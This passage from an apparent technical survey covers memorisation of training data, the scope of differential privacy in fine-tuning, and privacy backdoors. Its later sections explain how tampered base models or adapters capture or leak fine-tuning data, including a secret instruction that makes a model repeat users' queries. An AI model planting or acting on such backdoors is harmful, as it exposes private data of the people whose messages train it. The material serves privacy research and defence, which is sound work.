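A match may reflect good guessing, because some sentences have an obvious ending. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* by running the same test on similar text that the model never saw. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open language model, and 5,000 from articles written after its training ended. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages. They used the new articles to set an allowance for guessing of 1.84%, about a quarter of that rate, so short matches are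 not good evidence of memorisation. With 50 tokens, the model matched 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the new ones, which turned out to have been in the training data. Long matches are therefore good evidence of memorisation.

Failing to extract a passage is much weaker evidence about the training data than succeeding. If the model produces a passage with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, and reaching 95% takes about $3/p$ attempts. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which Llama 3.1 70B had trained on, with a later novel by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book had a higher probability than anything in the new one, apart from quotations of earlier texts, so the model had memorised something about them. But 100,000 attempts per passage would recover only 12.3% of the book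 word for word. An attacker making a thousand attempts per second would need several times the age of the universe to extract the least likely memorised passages.

A 10⁻²¹ probability that a model will output a person's address can reassure her if she is worried about strangers reading it. But it doesn't tell her whether the model contains information about her, and a different prompt might raise the probability. Memorisation also varied a great deal between books, and the same model showed practically no memorisation of another title.

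### Repeated text and larger models

Early estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise ranged from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). Repetition in the training data is one known reason models are much more likely to memorise some passages than others. It puts a key that appears 57,029 times in the crawl at far greater risk than a CV that appears once. Much repeated text, such as software licences, is harmless, but the auditors also found secrets that web developers had copied across hundreds of sites.

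A model's size also affects how much personal information it reproduces. Subramani and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the Pile, on 483 confirmed pieces of personal information. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7% of the items exactly, and the largest they tested, with 6.9 billion, completed 13.6%. For email addresses, the rate rose from 2.3% to 19.6%, levelling off at 2.8 billion parameters. Phone numbers showed no clear trend.

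These rates lack the control that Cooper and colleagues recommend. Email addresses are short and often guessable from a person's name and employer, so some of the 13.6% may not be memorisation, though a correct guess still exposes the person. One also cannot multiply 13.6% by the roughly 17 million items in the Pile, because the 483 came from equal samples of each type of detection, while most of the real items are email addresses.

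### What recent open models reproduce

The newest rates come from Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), who measured how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it, in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* They tested three base models with public training data: OLMo 3 32B, the 7-billion-parameter Comma, and a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text. They checked every output against the model's entire training corpus and counted those that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from it.

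| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

Under the third condition, the models produced the document's true continuation in only 1.0–2.2% of cases, mostly for documents with duplicates in the corpus. Most of the copied passages came from other documents, so the standard test would not have detected them.

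The 41.4% is less alarming than it looks because it comes from OLMo 3, whose copied passages were mainly programming exercises and code. Comma's were mostly licences, code and page templates. Repetition in the corpus explains much of the copying, but not all of it. When Barmina and colleagues counted only passages that occur once in the corpus, 5.1% of Comma's outputs under the third condition still contained one. Their search finds only exact copies, so some of these passages may have near-duplicates elsewhere in the corpus.

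The first row is probably the closest guide for the company in the earlier example, whose customers type ordinary questions. But the researchers did not use real customers' prompts. They also tested only base models, and fine-tuning might raise or lower the rates.

### Falling rates in Google's models

The best evidence that pretraining data poses little privacy risk comes from Google. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) both report much lower rates of memorisation than in the company's earlier models. The Gemma 3 versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had nearly the same rate. A detector that tends to flag too much found no personal information in any of the memorised outputs from either family. Together with the 0.74% for OLMo 2, these results make it hard to argue that current models routinely recite the private documents in their training data, since the models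 never reproduced most documents in these tests.

The decline partly depends on what is counted. The Gemini report notes that approximate copies have become more common relative to exact ones, and a slightly reworded sentence can still reveal a phone number. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) points out that an average can also fall while certain passages remain as easy to extract as before, which leaves the people in those passages no better protected. *VaultGemma* (2025) attributes the fall in the ordinary Gemma models to changes in architecture and training recipe. The developers did not achieve it through a privacy guarantee, and another change could reverse it.

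A corpus can contain a good deal of personal information even if a sample of it shows none. Suppose a developer tests a million random passages and finds no personal data in them. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. A corpus of a trillion tokens contains 10 billion passages of 100 tokens each, so the same test, run on all of them, could find personal data in up to 30,000.

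## What differential privacy in fine-tuning protects

Differentially private (DP) fine-tuning gives no guarantee for anything the base model learned in pretraining. People whose data is used in both stages also get a weaker guarantee than the published privacy budget suggests. Both limits follow from the definition of DP, and experiments on small image models have measured the resulting leaks.

### Which changes the bound covers

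Let $P$ be the pretraining data and $S$ the fine-tuning data. Pretraining is a procedure $G$ that turns $P$ into weights $w = G(P)$. DP fine-tuning is a procedure $F$ that takes $S$ and those weights, so the finished model is

$$F(S, G(P)).$$

For the company in the earlier example, $P$ is web text and $S$ is its customers' messages.

Choose any starting weights $w$ and let $S'$ be $S$ without one record. DP-SGD guarantees that for every set $E$ of possible finished models,

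$$\Pr[F(S,w)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[F(S',w)\in E]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with $S$ and $S'$ swapped. This is true of any $w$ that does not depend on $S$, even weights that someone has tampered with. Setting $w = G(P)$ gives a bound for each record in $S$, with $P$ held fixed.

Now suppose the record is a web page in $P$, and let $P'$ be $P$ without it. Removing the page changes the output from $F(S,G(P))$ to $F(S,G(P'))$. The inequality doesn't apply to this change, because it has the same $w$ on both sides and here the starting weights differ. The noise in fine-tuning doesn't necessarily hide the difference either. Many DP methods train only a new final layer and leave the other weights unchanged from pretraining, so anyone who downloads the finished model gets those weights.

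If a person's data is in both sets, removing her changes both arguments. One can make the change in two steps:

$$F(S,G(P))\;\rightarrow\;F(S',G(P))\;\rightarrow\;F(S',G(P')).$$

DP bounds the first step. The second changes the starting weights and has no bound, so the whole change has none either, however small ε is. The two sets can overlap without sharing identical records. If the privacy unit is a person, a customer whose messages appear nowhere in $P$ is still in both sets when a web page in $P$ contains her address.

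*Private Synthetic Text Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) concludes that if sensitive data was in both pre-training and fine-tuning, pre-training has already breached privacy and no claims about protection in fine-tuning are valid. This goes slightly too far. Once the base model exists, fine-tuning on a customer's messages with differential privacy can still add only a limited amount to what an attacker learns. That helps her decide whether to opt out, but it doesn't tell her whether the finished model reveals her data.

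### If pretraining were private too

If $G$ were also differentially private, composition would restore a bound for everyone. Give pretraining the budget $\varepsilon_G$ and fine-tuning the budget $\varepsilon_F$, and take both δ terms as zero for simplicity. Summing over the weights that pretraining could produce,

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr[F(S,G(P))\in E] &= \sum_w \Pr[G(P)=w]\,\Pr[F(S,w)\in E]\\
&\le \sum_w e^{\varepsilon_G}\Pr[G(P')=w]\; e^{\varepsilon_F}\Pr[F(S',w)\in E]\\
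&= e^{\varepsilon_G+\varepsilon_F}\,\Pr[F(S',G(P'))\in E].
\end{aligned}$$

Nonzero δ terms also add up. With $\varepsilon_G = 2$ and $\varepsilon_F = 0.5$, a person in both sets would have a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2.5$. For someone only in $P$, the bound is $\varepsilon_G$, because fine-tuning does not use the web text again and so counts as post-processing.

| Where the record appears | Bound with ordinary pretraining | Bound with DP pretraining |
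|---|---|---|
| Only in the fine-tuning data | $\varepsilon_F$ | $\varepsilon_F$ |
| Only in the pretraining data | None | $\varepsilon_G$ |
| In both | None | $\varepsilon_G+\varepsilon_F$ |

Few models qualify for the last column, though VaultGemma could be a starting point for one. The two budgets must also use the same privacy unit. If pretraining protects single text sequences and a customer's details appear in fifty sequences, her bound for that stage is roughly fifty times $\varepsilon_G$.

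Some simpler first steps only need to meet a weaker condition than DP. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) studies pipelines that clean the private data without DP before training on it with DP. One such step is deduplication, where the presence of one record can decide whether a similar one stays. An attack cited in the paper exploited this to increase the measured privacy loss of DP-SGD more than fivefold. The paper proves a privacy bound for the whole pipeline if changing one record alters few of the other cleaned records, or alters them only slightly. It works out the bound for deduplication, filling in missing values, rescaling and similar operations.

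Hu and colleagues mention that pretraining can also undermine a later guarantee, but their theorem covers only operations that turn records into cleaned records, and pretraining turns a corpus into weights. An equivalent result for pretraining would need a limit on how far one document can move the weights, such as the one DP-SGD imposes by clipping. Ordinary pretraining does not impose such a limit.

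### Detecting pretraining images through a fine-tuned model

A model without a bound may still leak little. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measures the leak with a new kind of membership inference. The attacker has no access to the base model and can only send images to the fine-tuned model, which returns a confidence score for each label. He uses these scores to try to tell pretraining images from fresh ones. The researchers assume that he knows the model's architecture and training method and can draw data similar to that used in pretraining and fine-tuning.

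Earlier attacks used the model's confidence in the correct label, but a fine-tuned model may no longer have that label. Abascal and colleagues found that its confidence in other labels can still reveal whether a picture was in the pretraining data. When a picture of a dugong (a sea mammal) had been in that data, fine-tuned models without a "dugong" label were more confident in "elephant" and "platypus" when shown it, while their confidence in "scissors" hardly changed.

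To use this pattern, the researchers pretrained 129 models, each on a random half of an image dataset, and fine-tuned them all on a new task. One model served as the target. The other 128 served as shadow models, which imitate the target and have training data the attacker knows. About half of the shadow models had been pretrained on any given test image. The researchers ran each shadow model on eight randomly cropped or flipped versions of the image, which produced 1,024 lists of confidence scores. They trained a small classifier on these lists to predict whether a model had been pretrained on the image, then applied it to the target's scores. They did this for 1,000 or 2,000 test images, depending on the dataset, with 128 different targets.

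Most of the models were first trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The most similar new task, Coarse CIFAR-100, used different pictures from the same set, sorted into 20 broader classes. The larger models were first trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and then fine-tuned on the 101 object types of Caltech 101. Random guessing would give equal true and false positive rates.

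| Pretraining → fine-tuning | Fine-tuning budget | True positives at 0.1% false positives | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → Coarse CIFAR-100 | No DP | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| | ε = 1 | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| | ε = 0.5 | 3.3% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | No DP | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| | ε = 1 | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| | ε = 0.5 | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet → Caltech 101 | No DP | 20.7% | 41.5% |

On Coarse CIFAR-100, DP fine-tuning at ε = 0.5 reduced the detection rate from 5.7% to 3.3%, still 33 times the rate from guessing. The reduction looks like a side effect, since halving the privacy budget from 1 to 0.5 made no difference, and on CIFAR-10 the rate at ε = 0.5 was about the same as without DP. Abascal and colleagues attribute the small drop to the loss of accuracy on the new task. All the models in the table kept their pretrained weights frozen and trained only a final layer, so the noise did not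 affect the weights learned from the pretraining images.

Fine-tuning does hide some evidence of which examples were in the pretraining data. An attacker with direct access to the CIFAR-100 base models could detect 15.6% of members at the same false positive rate. When the researchers updated nearly all the weights of the Caltech 101 models, the detection rate fell from 20.7% to 7.7%. It was only 0.5% for CIFAR-100 models that they retrained completely to recognise cat and dog breeds. These tests did not use DP, so they don't show how much would leak if a company updated every layer with DP.

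The attack also worked on Transformer-XL, a 283-million-parameter language model. After the model was fine-tuned without DP to sort encyclopedia entries by topic, the attack identified 3.4% of its pretraining passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had only one pretrained version of the model and could not compare versions trained with and without the same passage.

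The image models trained on each of their 25,000 or 50,000 pictures at least 100 times. A large language model typically sees most of its documents once or a few times, so it has much less opportunity to memorise any one of them. The study shows that DP fine-tuning can leave pretraining data exposed, but its rates are a poor estimate of how exposed a web page is in a current chatbot.

### The same images in both stages

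Abascal and colleagues also tested the case in the last row of the earlier table, with images in place of people. They copied about 1,000 images from the pretraining data into the fine-tuning data, trained the final layer with DP, and ran the attack on those images.

If the whole process had satisfied DP at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the bound from the definition would be

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{0.5}\times 0.001+0.00001 = 0.00166,$$

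or about 0.17% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack reached 2.5%, roughly fifteen times as much. The other settings gave similar results:

| Fine-tuning budget | False positive rate | Most that DP in both stages would allow | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 2.5% |
| ε = 0.5 | 1% | 1.65% | 8.5% |
| ε = 1 | 0.1% | 0.27% | 4.2% |
| ε = 1 | 1% | 2.72% | 12.6% |

Solving the inequality for ε shows that a true positive rate of 2.5% at a 0.1% false positive rate requires ε of at least $\ln(0.02499/0.001)\approx 3.2$, whereas the company would have advertised 0.5. For the models fine-tuned at ε = 1, the minimum is about 3.7. A better attack could only raise these minimums.

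These results are consistent with the theorem, which treats the starting weights as fixed. They also don't show that reusing a picture in DP fine-tuning increased the leak. At ε = 0.5, the attack found 2.5% of the pictures used in both stages and 3.3% of those used only in pretraining. At ε = 1, the order was reversed, with 4.2% and 3.2%. Most of the leak therefore probably came from pretraining, and the fine-tuning budget was the wrong number to quote for these pictures.

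### How often private data is already in the corpus

Researchers can sometimes avoid overlap by selecting fine-tuning data by date. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* fine-tunes GPT-J on Wikipedia articles created after 2020, when the model's pretraining data had already been collected. A company would find this harder because it may not know when its base model's data ends, and a message written this year can repeat an address that has been online for a decade.

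Overlap also occurs in datasets with restricted access. In *SynBench*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested methods that use a language model to replace private records with artificial ones under a DP guarantee. One of their datasets, PsyTAR, contains patients' descriptions of drug side effects and requires a data use agreement. They estimate that 9.5% of it appears in RedPajama, a public web corpus they used as a stand-in for Llama's undisclosed training data. This overlap is plausible because the descriptions came from social media posts. In a second dataset, of sentences from cancer research, about half the training samples were in OLMo 2's public training corpus, which they could check directly. They searched for exact matches, so they would have missed paraphrases.

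Overlap can also make a DP method look better than it is. When Sun and colleagues increased the share of the cancer sentences that OLMo 2 had already seen, classifiers trained on the artificial records it generated improved by up to 3.4%. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a more general problem in which closer resemblance between the pretraining data and the private data improves expected performance but makes it harder to believe that the pretraining data was not sensitive.

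These tests provide only weak evidence that overlap caused extra leaks. At ε = 0.5, attacks on one method's artificial records exceeded the theoretical maximum for PsyTAR, but only at false positive rates between 10% and 20%. The same happened with a set of hospital discharge summaries for which Sun and colleagues had detected no overlap. They suggest that fine-tuning may reinforce records the model has already seen, but warn that some of these estimates are sensitive to sampling error.

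### Audits of DP-adapted language models

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of overlap in language models. It uses DP to fine-tune models trained on the Pile, whose contents are public, on text with varying relationships to the Pile. The paper reports AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. The table shows averages over four fine-tuning methods for Pythia 1B, against an attacker who can train a similar model on similar data.

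| Fine-tuning text | In the Pile? | AUC at ε = 8 | AUC at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, training portion | Yes | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Books, held-out portion | No, but from the same source | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Chat dialogues with summaries | No | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| German Wikipedia | No | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Books that the base model had already trained on were no easier to detect than other books. The base model was the same throughout, so the attacker was trying to detect only whether a text had been used in fine-tuning, which is the change DP bounds. Abascal and colleagues asked a different question, so this result is less reassuring than it may look for people in both datasets.

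Marek and colleagues do define the missing test. In one version of their membership game, the attacker knows that a text was used in both pretraining and fine-tuning or in neither, and must decide which. This could happen if a hospital's records leaked onto the web and the hospital later fine-tuned a model on the same records. Evidence that a record was in the pretraining data would then reveal that it was also in the hospital's data. Running this test would require pretraining language models with and without the same records, which takes much more compute than fine-tuning one model repeatedly.

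Marek and colleagues also conclude that text resembling the pretraining data leaks more, even when the two don't overlap. The averages support this only weakly, since the chat dialogues leaked as much as the books at ε = 8. A simpler attack, which compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, gives a more consistent but small difference. At ε = 8 it averaged 0.55 on text from the Pile's own sources and 0.51 on the other two datasets.

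The absolute figures for the stronger attack also call for caution. Under pure DP, with δ = 0, the highest possible AUC is $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or about 0.525 at ε = 0.1, and a small δ barely changes it. Some of the averages in the table exceed 0.6, and one fine-tuning method reached 0.80 on computer code. AUCs this high are impossible if the privacy accounting is correct and members differ from non-members only in one protected record. Part of the explanation may be that the guarantee covers chunks of 256 tokens rather than whole files. If one file contributed 14 chunks, the guarantee for the whole file would be about ε = 1.4, which would allow an AUC of 0.80. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these results are not a sound basis for the paper's recommendation to use budgets below 0.1.

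Another of their tests, with a result that is easier to interpret, looks at the pretraining data itself. They took 505 passages from the Pile that earlier work had found a larger Pythia model to have memorised. After DP fine-tuning on other text, Pythia 1B could often still reproduce more than 460 of them word for word. The main exception was prefix tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains extra inputs that steer it. With prefix tuning at ε = 0.1, the number fell to around 430. Even this protects little if the model can be downloaded, since anyone can remove the prefix and query the original weights.

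### A perfect budget without fine-tuning

The narrow scope of ε is clearest when there is no fine-tuning. Suppose a company ignores its private data and deploys the base model unchanged. Then $F(S,w)=w$ for every $S$, so removing a record from $S$ changes nothing, and the definition holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

Tramèr and colleagues give the example of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. It correctly classifies 96.2% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 without any training on that dataset, only a few points below the best result of about 99%. This counts as perfect privacy for CIFAR-10 (ε = 0), and ε would still be 0 if CLIP had memorised all 400 million of its own training images. Similarly, the company could offer its customers an unmodified GPT-2 at ε = 0, and the model would still complete Peter W.'s phone number.

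An ε of zero is correct for a model that never used the customers' messages, because it cannot leak them. But ranking models by ε would be a mistake. A developer can often reach a given accuracy with a smaller ε by starting from a base model that has learned more from the web, but this increases the amount of data outside the guarantee, which ε does not measure.

### Whether such a model is "private"

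Defenders of DP fine-tuning can accept all of this. The theorem is true, and a careful paper states which dataset it covers. Tramèr and colleagues themselves call the guarantee "rigorous and precise" and agree that DP is not technically at fault when a model reveals its pretraining data. Defenders can argue that the fault lies in how the guarantee is described, and that the company should say it protects the messages customers send but makes no promise about data from the web. Peter W. would then have no false promise to complain about.

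Tramèr and colleagues reply that people don't understand the word "private" that way, so they expect cases like Peter W.'s to damage trust in DP. They also argue that treating the whole web as public is worse in a model sold as privacy-preserving than in an ordinary one, because it dilutes the meaning of the term.

The defence is mathematically correct, and more precise wording would remove much of the problem for people who appear only in the pretraining data, because they would at least know that nobody had promised them anything. The prediction about trust is untested, so it is a weak reason to abandon a method that does protect the customers' messages.

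Wording the guarantee precisely helps less with customers who are in both datasets. The company can truthfully tell every customer that using their messages adds at most ε to what the base model already reveals. But many will want to know whether a stranger could learn their secrets from the finished model, and that depends on whether those secrets were also in the pretraining data. A company that downloads a base model with an undisclosed corpus cannot find out which customers this affects.

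## Differential privacy when the pretrained model has been tampered with

A base model can leak its own pretraining data even if everyone who built it was honest. Before the company downloads the model, a dishonest supplier can also add a privacy backdoor, which is a change to the weights that makes the model leak the customers' messages the company later fine-tunes it on.

DP fine-tuning limits this leak, because its guarantee holds even for weights that someone has tampered with. But developers often choose a weak limit and count on real attacks leaking much less than it allows, and a backdoor can remove most of that margin.

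### A unit that stores one example

In ordinary fine-tuning, thousands of examples change the same weights, so an attacker can't simply read one example from the result. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed how an attacker can keep one example separate. The attacker alters some of the model's units, small components that output zero unless their input passes a threshold, so that each responds to very few examples. When a unit responds, the training update to its weights is a multiple of the example, which leaves a copy in the weights. The same update pushes the unit so far below its threshold that it stays inactive for the rest of training, so later examples can't overwrite the copy. The attacker recovers the example by comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning.

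The unit shuts off only if the model misclassifies the captured example. An active unit makes the model's answer practically random, so with 101 classes it is wrong about 99% of the time. If the answer is right, the unit stays active, mixes many examples together and can ruin the whole model.

Feng and Tramèr tested these backdoors on ViT, an image model fine-tuned on Caltech 101, and on BERT, fine-tuned on a set of questions sorted into 50 types. The backdoors captured recognisable grey, low-resolution pictures and nearly perfect copies of questions, some with stray words at the end. The fine-tuned ViT reached 83% test accuracy and BERT reached 78%. An unmodified ViT reached 95%, so a company that knew what to expect might notice the difference. They suggest that a supplier could hide the loss by starting from a larger model, but they did not test this. They also left out runs in which fine-tuning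 failed, reasoning that a victim would retry with other settings.

The attacker needs a copy of the finished model to read captured examples from its weights. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr could reconstruct pictures only from a small, simple network, but queries were enough for perfect membership inference. The attacker designs a unit that responds to just one record, which he already knows, and later checks whether the model's output on that record has changed sharply. Without DP, he learns with certainty whether the company used the record.

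### How the attack approaches the proved bound

With DP, the attacker can no longer be certain. The guarantee still applies even if he knows the record he is looking for, provided he chose the weights without knowing whether the company holds it. Feng and Tramèr therefore did not break it. They showed that leakage can come close to the maximum it allows:

1. Clipping limits the record's gradient to length $C$ each time training uses it. In the worst case that the proof considers, this whole length falls on weights that no other record changes, and the attacker sees every noisy update.
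2. In an ordinary model, the record's gradient is spread over many weights that other records also change, and an outsider sees only the final model. Attacks therefore usually achieve much less than the proof allows.
3. The backdoor concentrates the target's gradient on a few chosen weights, which other records leave alone. In the experiments, at least 97% of its length fell there.
4. The attacker still sees only the final model, but the updates accumulate. If training uses the record $k$ times in $T$ steps, the chosen weights move a total of $kC$ in a direction he knows. The accumulated noise in that direction has standard deviation $\sigma C\sqrt{T}$. He guesses "member" if the total movement is large enough.

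Feng and Tramèr used a small image network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned only its top layers on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8, training took about 15,600 steps with σ = 1 and used each record about 156 times. The target record therefore moved the chosen weights by $156C$, compared with noise of about $125C$. They calculated a lower bound on the true privacy loss from the distributions of those weights with and without the record.

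| Proved ε | Minimum ε with the backdoor | Largest factor the proof allows | Factor the attack reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 20 | 9 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 148 | 37 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 2,981 | 320 |

The paper calls this nearly tight. That is fair for ε itself, where the attack reaches about 72% of the bound in most settings, but at ε = 8 the corresponding factors of e^ε still differ ninefold.

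The experiment also conveniently freezes the lower layers, which keeps the backdoor stable, and its calculation assumes that noise never changes which wrong answer the model gives for the target. The fine-tuned models classified only 36% to 52% of test pictures correctly, which is poor for CIFAR-10, so a company might have rejected them.

### What this means for a company that accepted ε = 8

A bound of 2,981 is not reassuring, so a company that settles for ε = 8 is probably relying on audits. An audit attacks trained models and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) reports that earlier audits of finished models at ε = 8 found an ε of only about 2 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, which correspond to factors of about 7 and 5.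 With Feng and Tramèr's backdoor, the factor is about 320, even though the company's own procedure is the same.

With these settings, even when the record is present, only about one training run in 20,000 would produce evidence as strong as the factor of 320. The true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% is a better guide to the typical risk. It is about 3.3% with the backdoor, while an audited ε of 1.6 corresponds to about 0.4% if the noise has the same bell-shaped distribution. The backdoor therefore makes the targeted record roughly nine times as easy to detect at that error rate, but the attacker would still miss it about 97% of the time.

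I think this means a company that doesn't trust its supplier should choose a privacy budget whose proven bound it could accept, and shouldn't rely on attacks having been weak against other models. It doesn't mean that ε = 8 is useless. At ε = 1, the bound would limit the same true positive rate to about 0.27%, whatever the supplier had done to the weights.

### Starting weights that narrow the gap without a hidden unit

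Annamalai and De Cristofaro reached a similar result by running attacks instead of calculating their success. They trained 100 small image networks with a blank picture in the data and 100 without it, then tried to tell the two groups apart. They compared random starting weights with weights from ordinary training on similar pictures. A model that already handles ordinary pictures well produces small gradients for them, so the blank picture has relatively more influence.

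| Proved ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, pretrained start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

The pretrained weights were chosen to make the attack succeed, but they contain no special units. An honest supplier could produce similar weights by accident. The near-zero results at ε = 1 are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because an audit with so few models cannot reliably detect a small leak.

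The gap between the proved ε and the audited ε was small when the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet and chose an especially revealing target picture. At a proved ε of 10, the audited ε was more than 7.6 with either way of setting the last layer's starting weights. A large gap in one audit may therefore reflect the auditor's choice of model and records.

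The current privacy bound matches the leakage measured for attackers who can observe training, according to *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023). A better proof might show that outsiders who see only the final model learn less than the bound allows. But *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs an artificial loss function for which the bound cannot be improved even when only the final model is released, so any tighter bound would have to assume something about the training problem. Feng and Tramèr point out that this assumption would have to rule out backdoors. A company that downloads weights from a stranger would find that assumption hard to check.

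### Attackers who can only send queries

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) published a different attack, also titled *Privacy Backdoors*. Instead of building special units, their attacker trains the base model further so that its loss on chosen records is unusually high or low. Fine-tuning then changes that loss differently depending on whether the company's data includes the record. The attacker detects the difference by querying the fine-tuned model, without seeing its weights. As in other membership inference attacks, he must already have the records he wants to test.

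The table gives true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate, without DP.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary base model | Backdoored base model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia text with personal details added | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| The same text, using LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| Medical notes with invented patients added | 2.4% | 93.3% |

LoRA, a popular method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices, reduced the leak but did not prevent it. The backdoor was also harder to notice than Feng and Tramèr's, with accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning at 74.8% instead of 75.0%. The language results probably overstate the risk to a message that appears once, because the researchers put ten copies of each set of personal details into the Wikipedia text.

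Annamalai and De Cristofaro note that Wen and colleagues did not audit DP training. The DP guarantee would also apply to their attack. If the company protected all ten copies together at ε = 1, the true positive rates in the table could not exceed about 2.7%.

A later attack recovers text that the attacker does not already have. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer a secret instruction by repeating users' queries from their training data. After someone fine-tuned such a model on 5,000 new examples, the instruction made it repeat queries from those examples. In realistic conditions, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the new queries word for word. Using LoRA for the fine-tuning made little difference, and longer fine-tuning strengthened the attack because the model memorised more.

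DP-SGD nearly stopped this backdoor. In a test on maths problems, the average share of an output that matched a real query fell from 50.9% to about 1%, even at ε = 100. But a privacy budget that large gives almost no formal guarantee, and this backdoor, unlike Feng and Tramèr's, was not designed to withstand noise. Accuracy also fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, so the low leakage may mainly reflect how little the models learned. One test with such a large drop is weak evidence of how much accuracy well-tuned DP fine-tuning would lose.

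Zhang and colleagues describe their defences as unsatisfactory, but one simple change worked well. When they computed the training loss only on the answers and not on the queries, the average match dropped from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for a model with no backdoor. This would suit a company that wants its chatbot to learn from its staff's replies, though it protects only the customers' messages. It would not help a company that wants the model to learn from those messages.

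### LoRA and federated learning

Feng and Tramèr tested data theft under full fine-tuning and left LoRA to later work. Their units rely on an activation function, which lets a unit output zero, but LoRA's matrices are typically not followed by one, as Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) explain in *MineGrad*. *MineGrad* gets around this by tampering with both the base model and the LoRA matrices, and it recovers text and images. The attacker is a server in federated learning, where users train on their own devices and send back only their model updates. The server sees each user's updates directly, unlike an outsider querying a finished chatbot.

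Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, extend the idea of one unit per example to generative models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. In their attack, the server supplies a tampered adapter (a small trainable add-on) and recovers 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning samples, even when it sees only the sum of all users' updates. The 2024 attack worked only on classifiers and captured far fewer examples. The paper does not show that someone could do the same from a finished model after thousands of further training steps.

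*TriShield* (2026) proposes that each user inspect the adapter before training and look for patterns that this attack needs, such as several nearly identical rows of weights. This defence may catch the known version of the attack, but an attacker who has read about it can try to design a version without those patterns.

Behavioural tests have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues could expose their own backdoor by asking the model, in slightly different words, for training queries. When they replaced the secret instruction with a nonsense phrase, the same test gave results close to those for a clean model.

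### Trust in downloaded weights

Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A checksum from a trusted source protects against a tampered copy uploaded by someone else, but not against a backdoor planted by the original developer, because the official file and its checksum then already include the backdoor.

All these attackers control weights that the victim uses. Someone who can only publish web pages cannot set individual units in a model, so these experiments do not show that they could create the same backdoor. The researchers also built the tampered models themselves, so the experiments do not measure how common privacy backdoors are among models that people download.

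DP fine-tuning offers the strongest protection here because it does not depend on finding the backdoor. But its privacy proof holds only if the company's computers actually run DP-SGD. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) points out that people often run custom code that comes with downloaded weights, and wrongly assume that training on their own premises keeps the data private. If that code interferes with the training procedure, the ε the company calculated may not apply to the training it actually ran.

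## Poisoned documents in pretraining data

Someone who cannot alter a model's weights may still influence it by publishing text that developers later collect for pretraining. In experiments, a few hundred documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and the usual privacy budgets give no useful bound on the combined influence of that many documents. The threat to deployed models is less clear, because the experiments used fairly small models and the real cases reported so far mostly involve chatbots that looked up planted pages while answering.

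### Routes into a corpus

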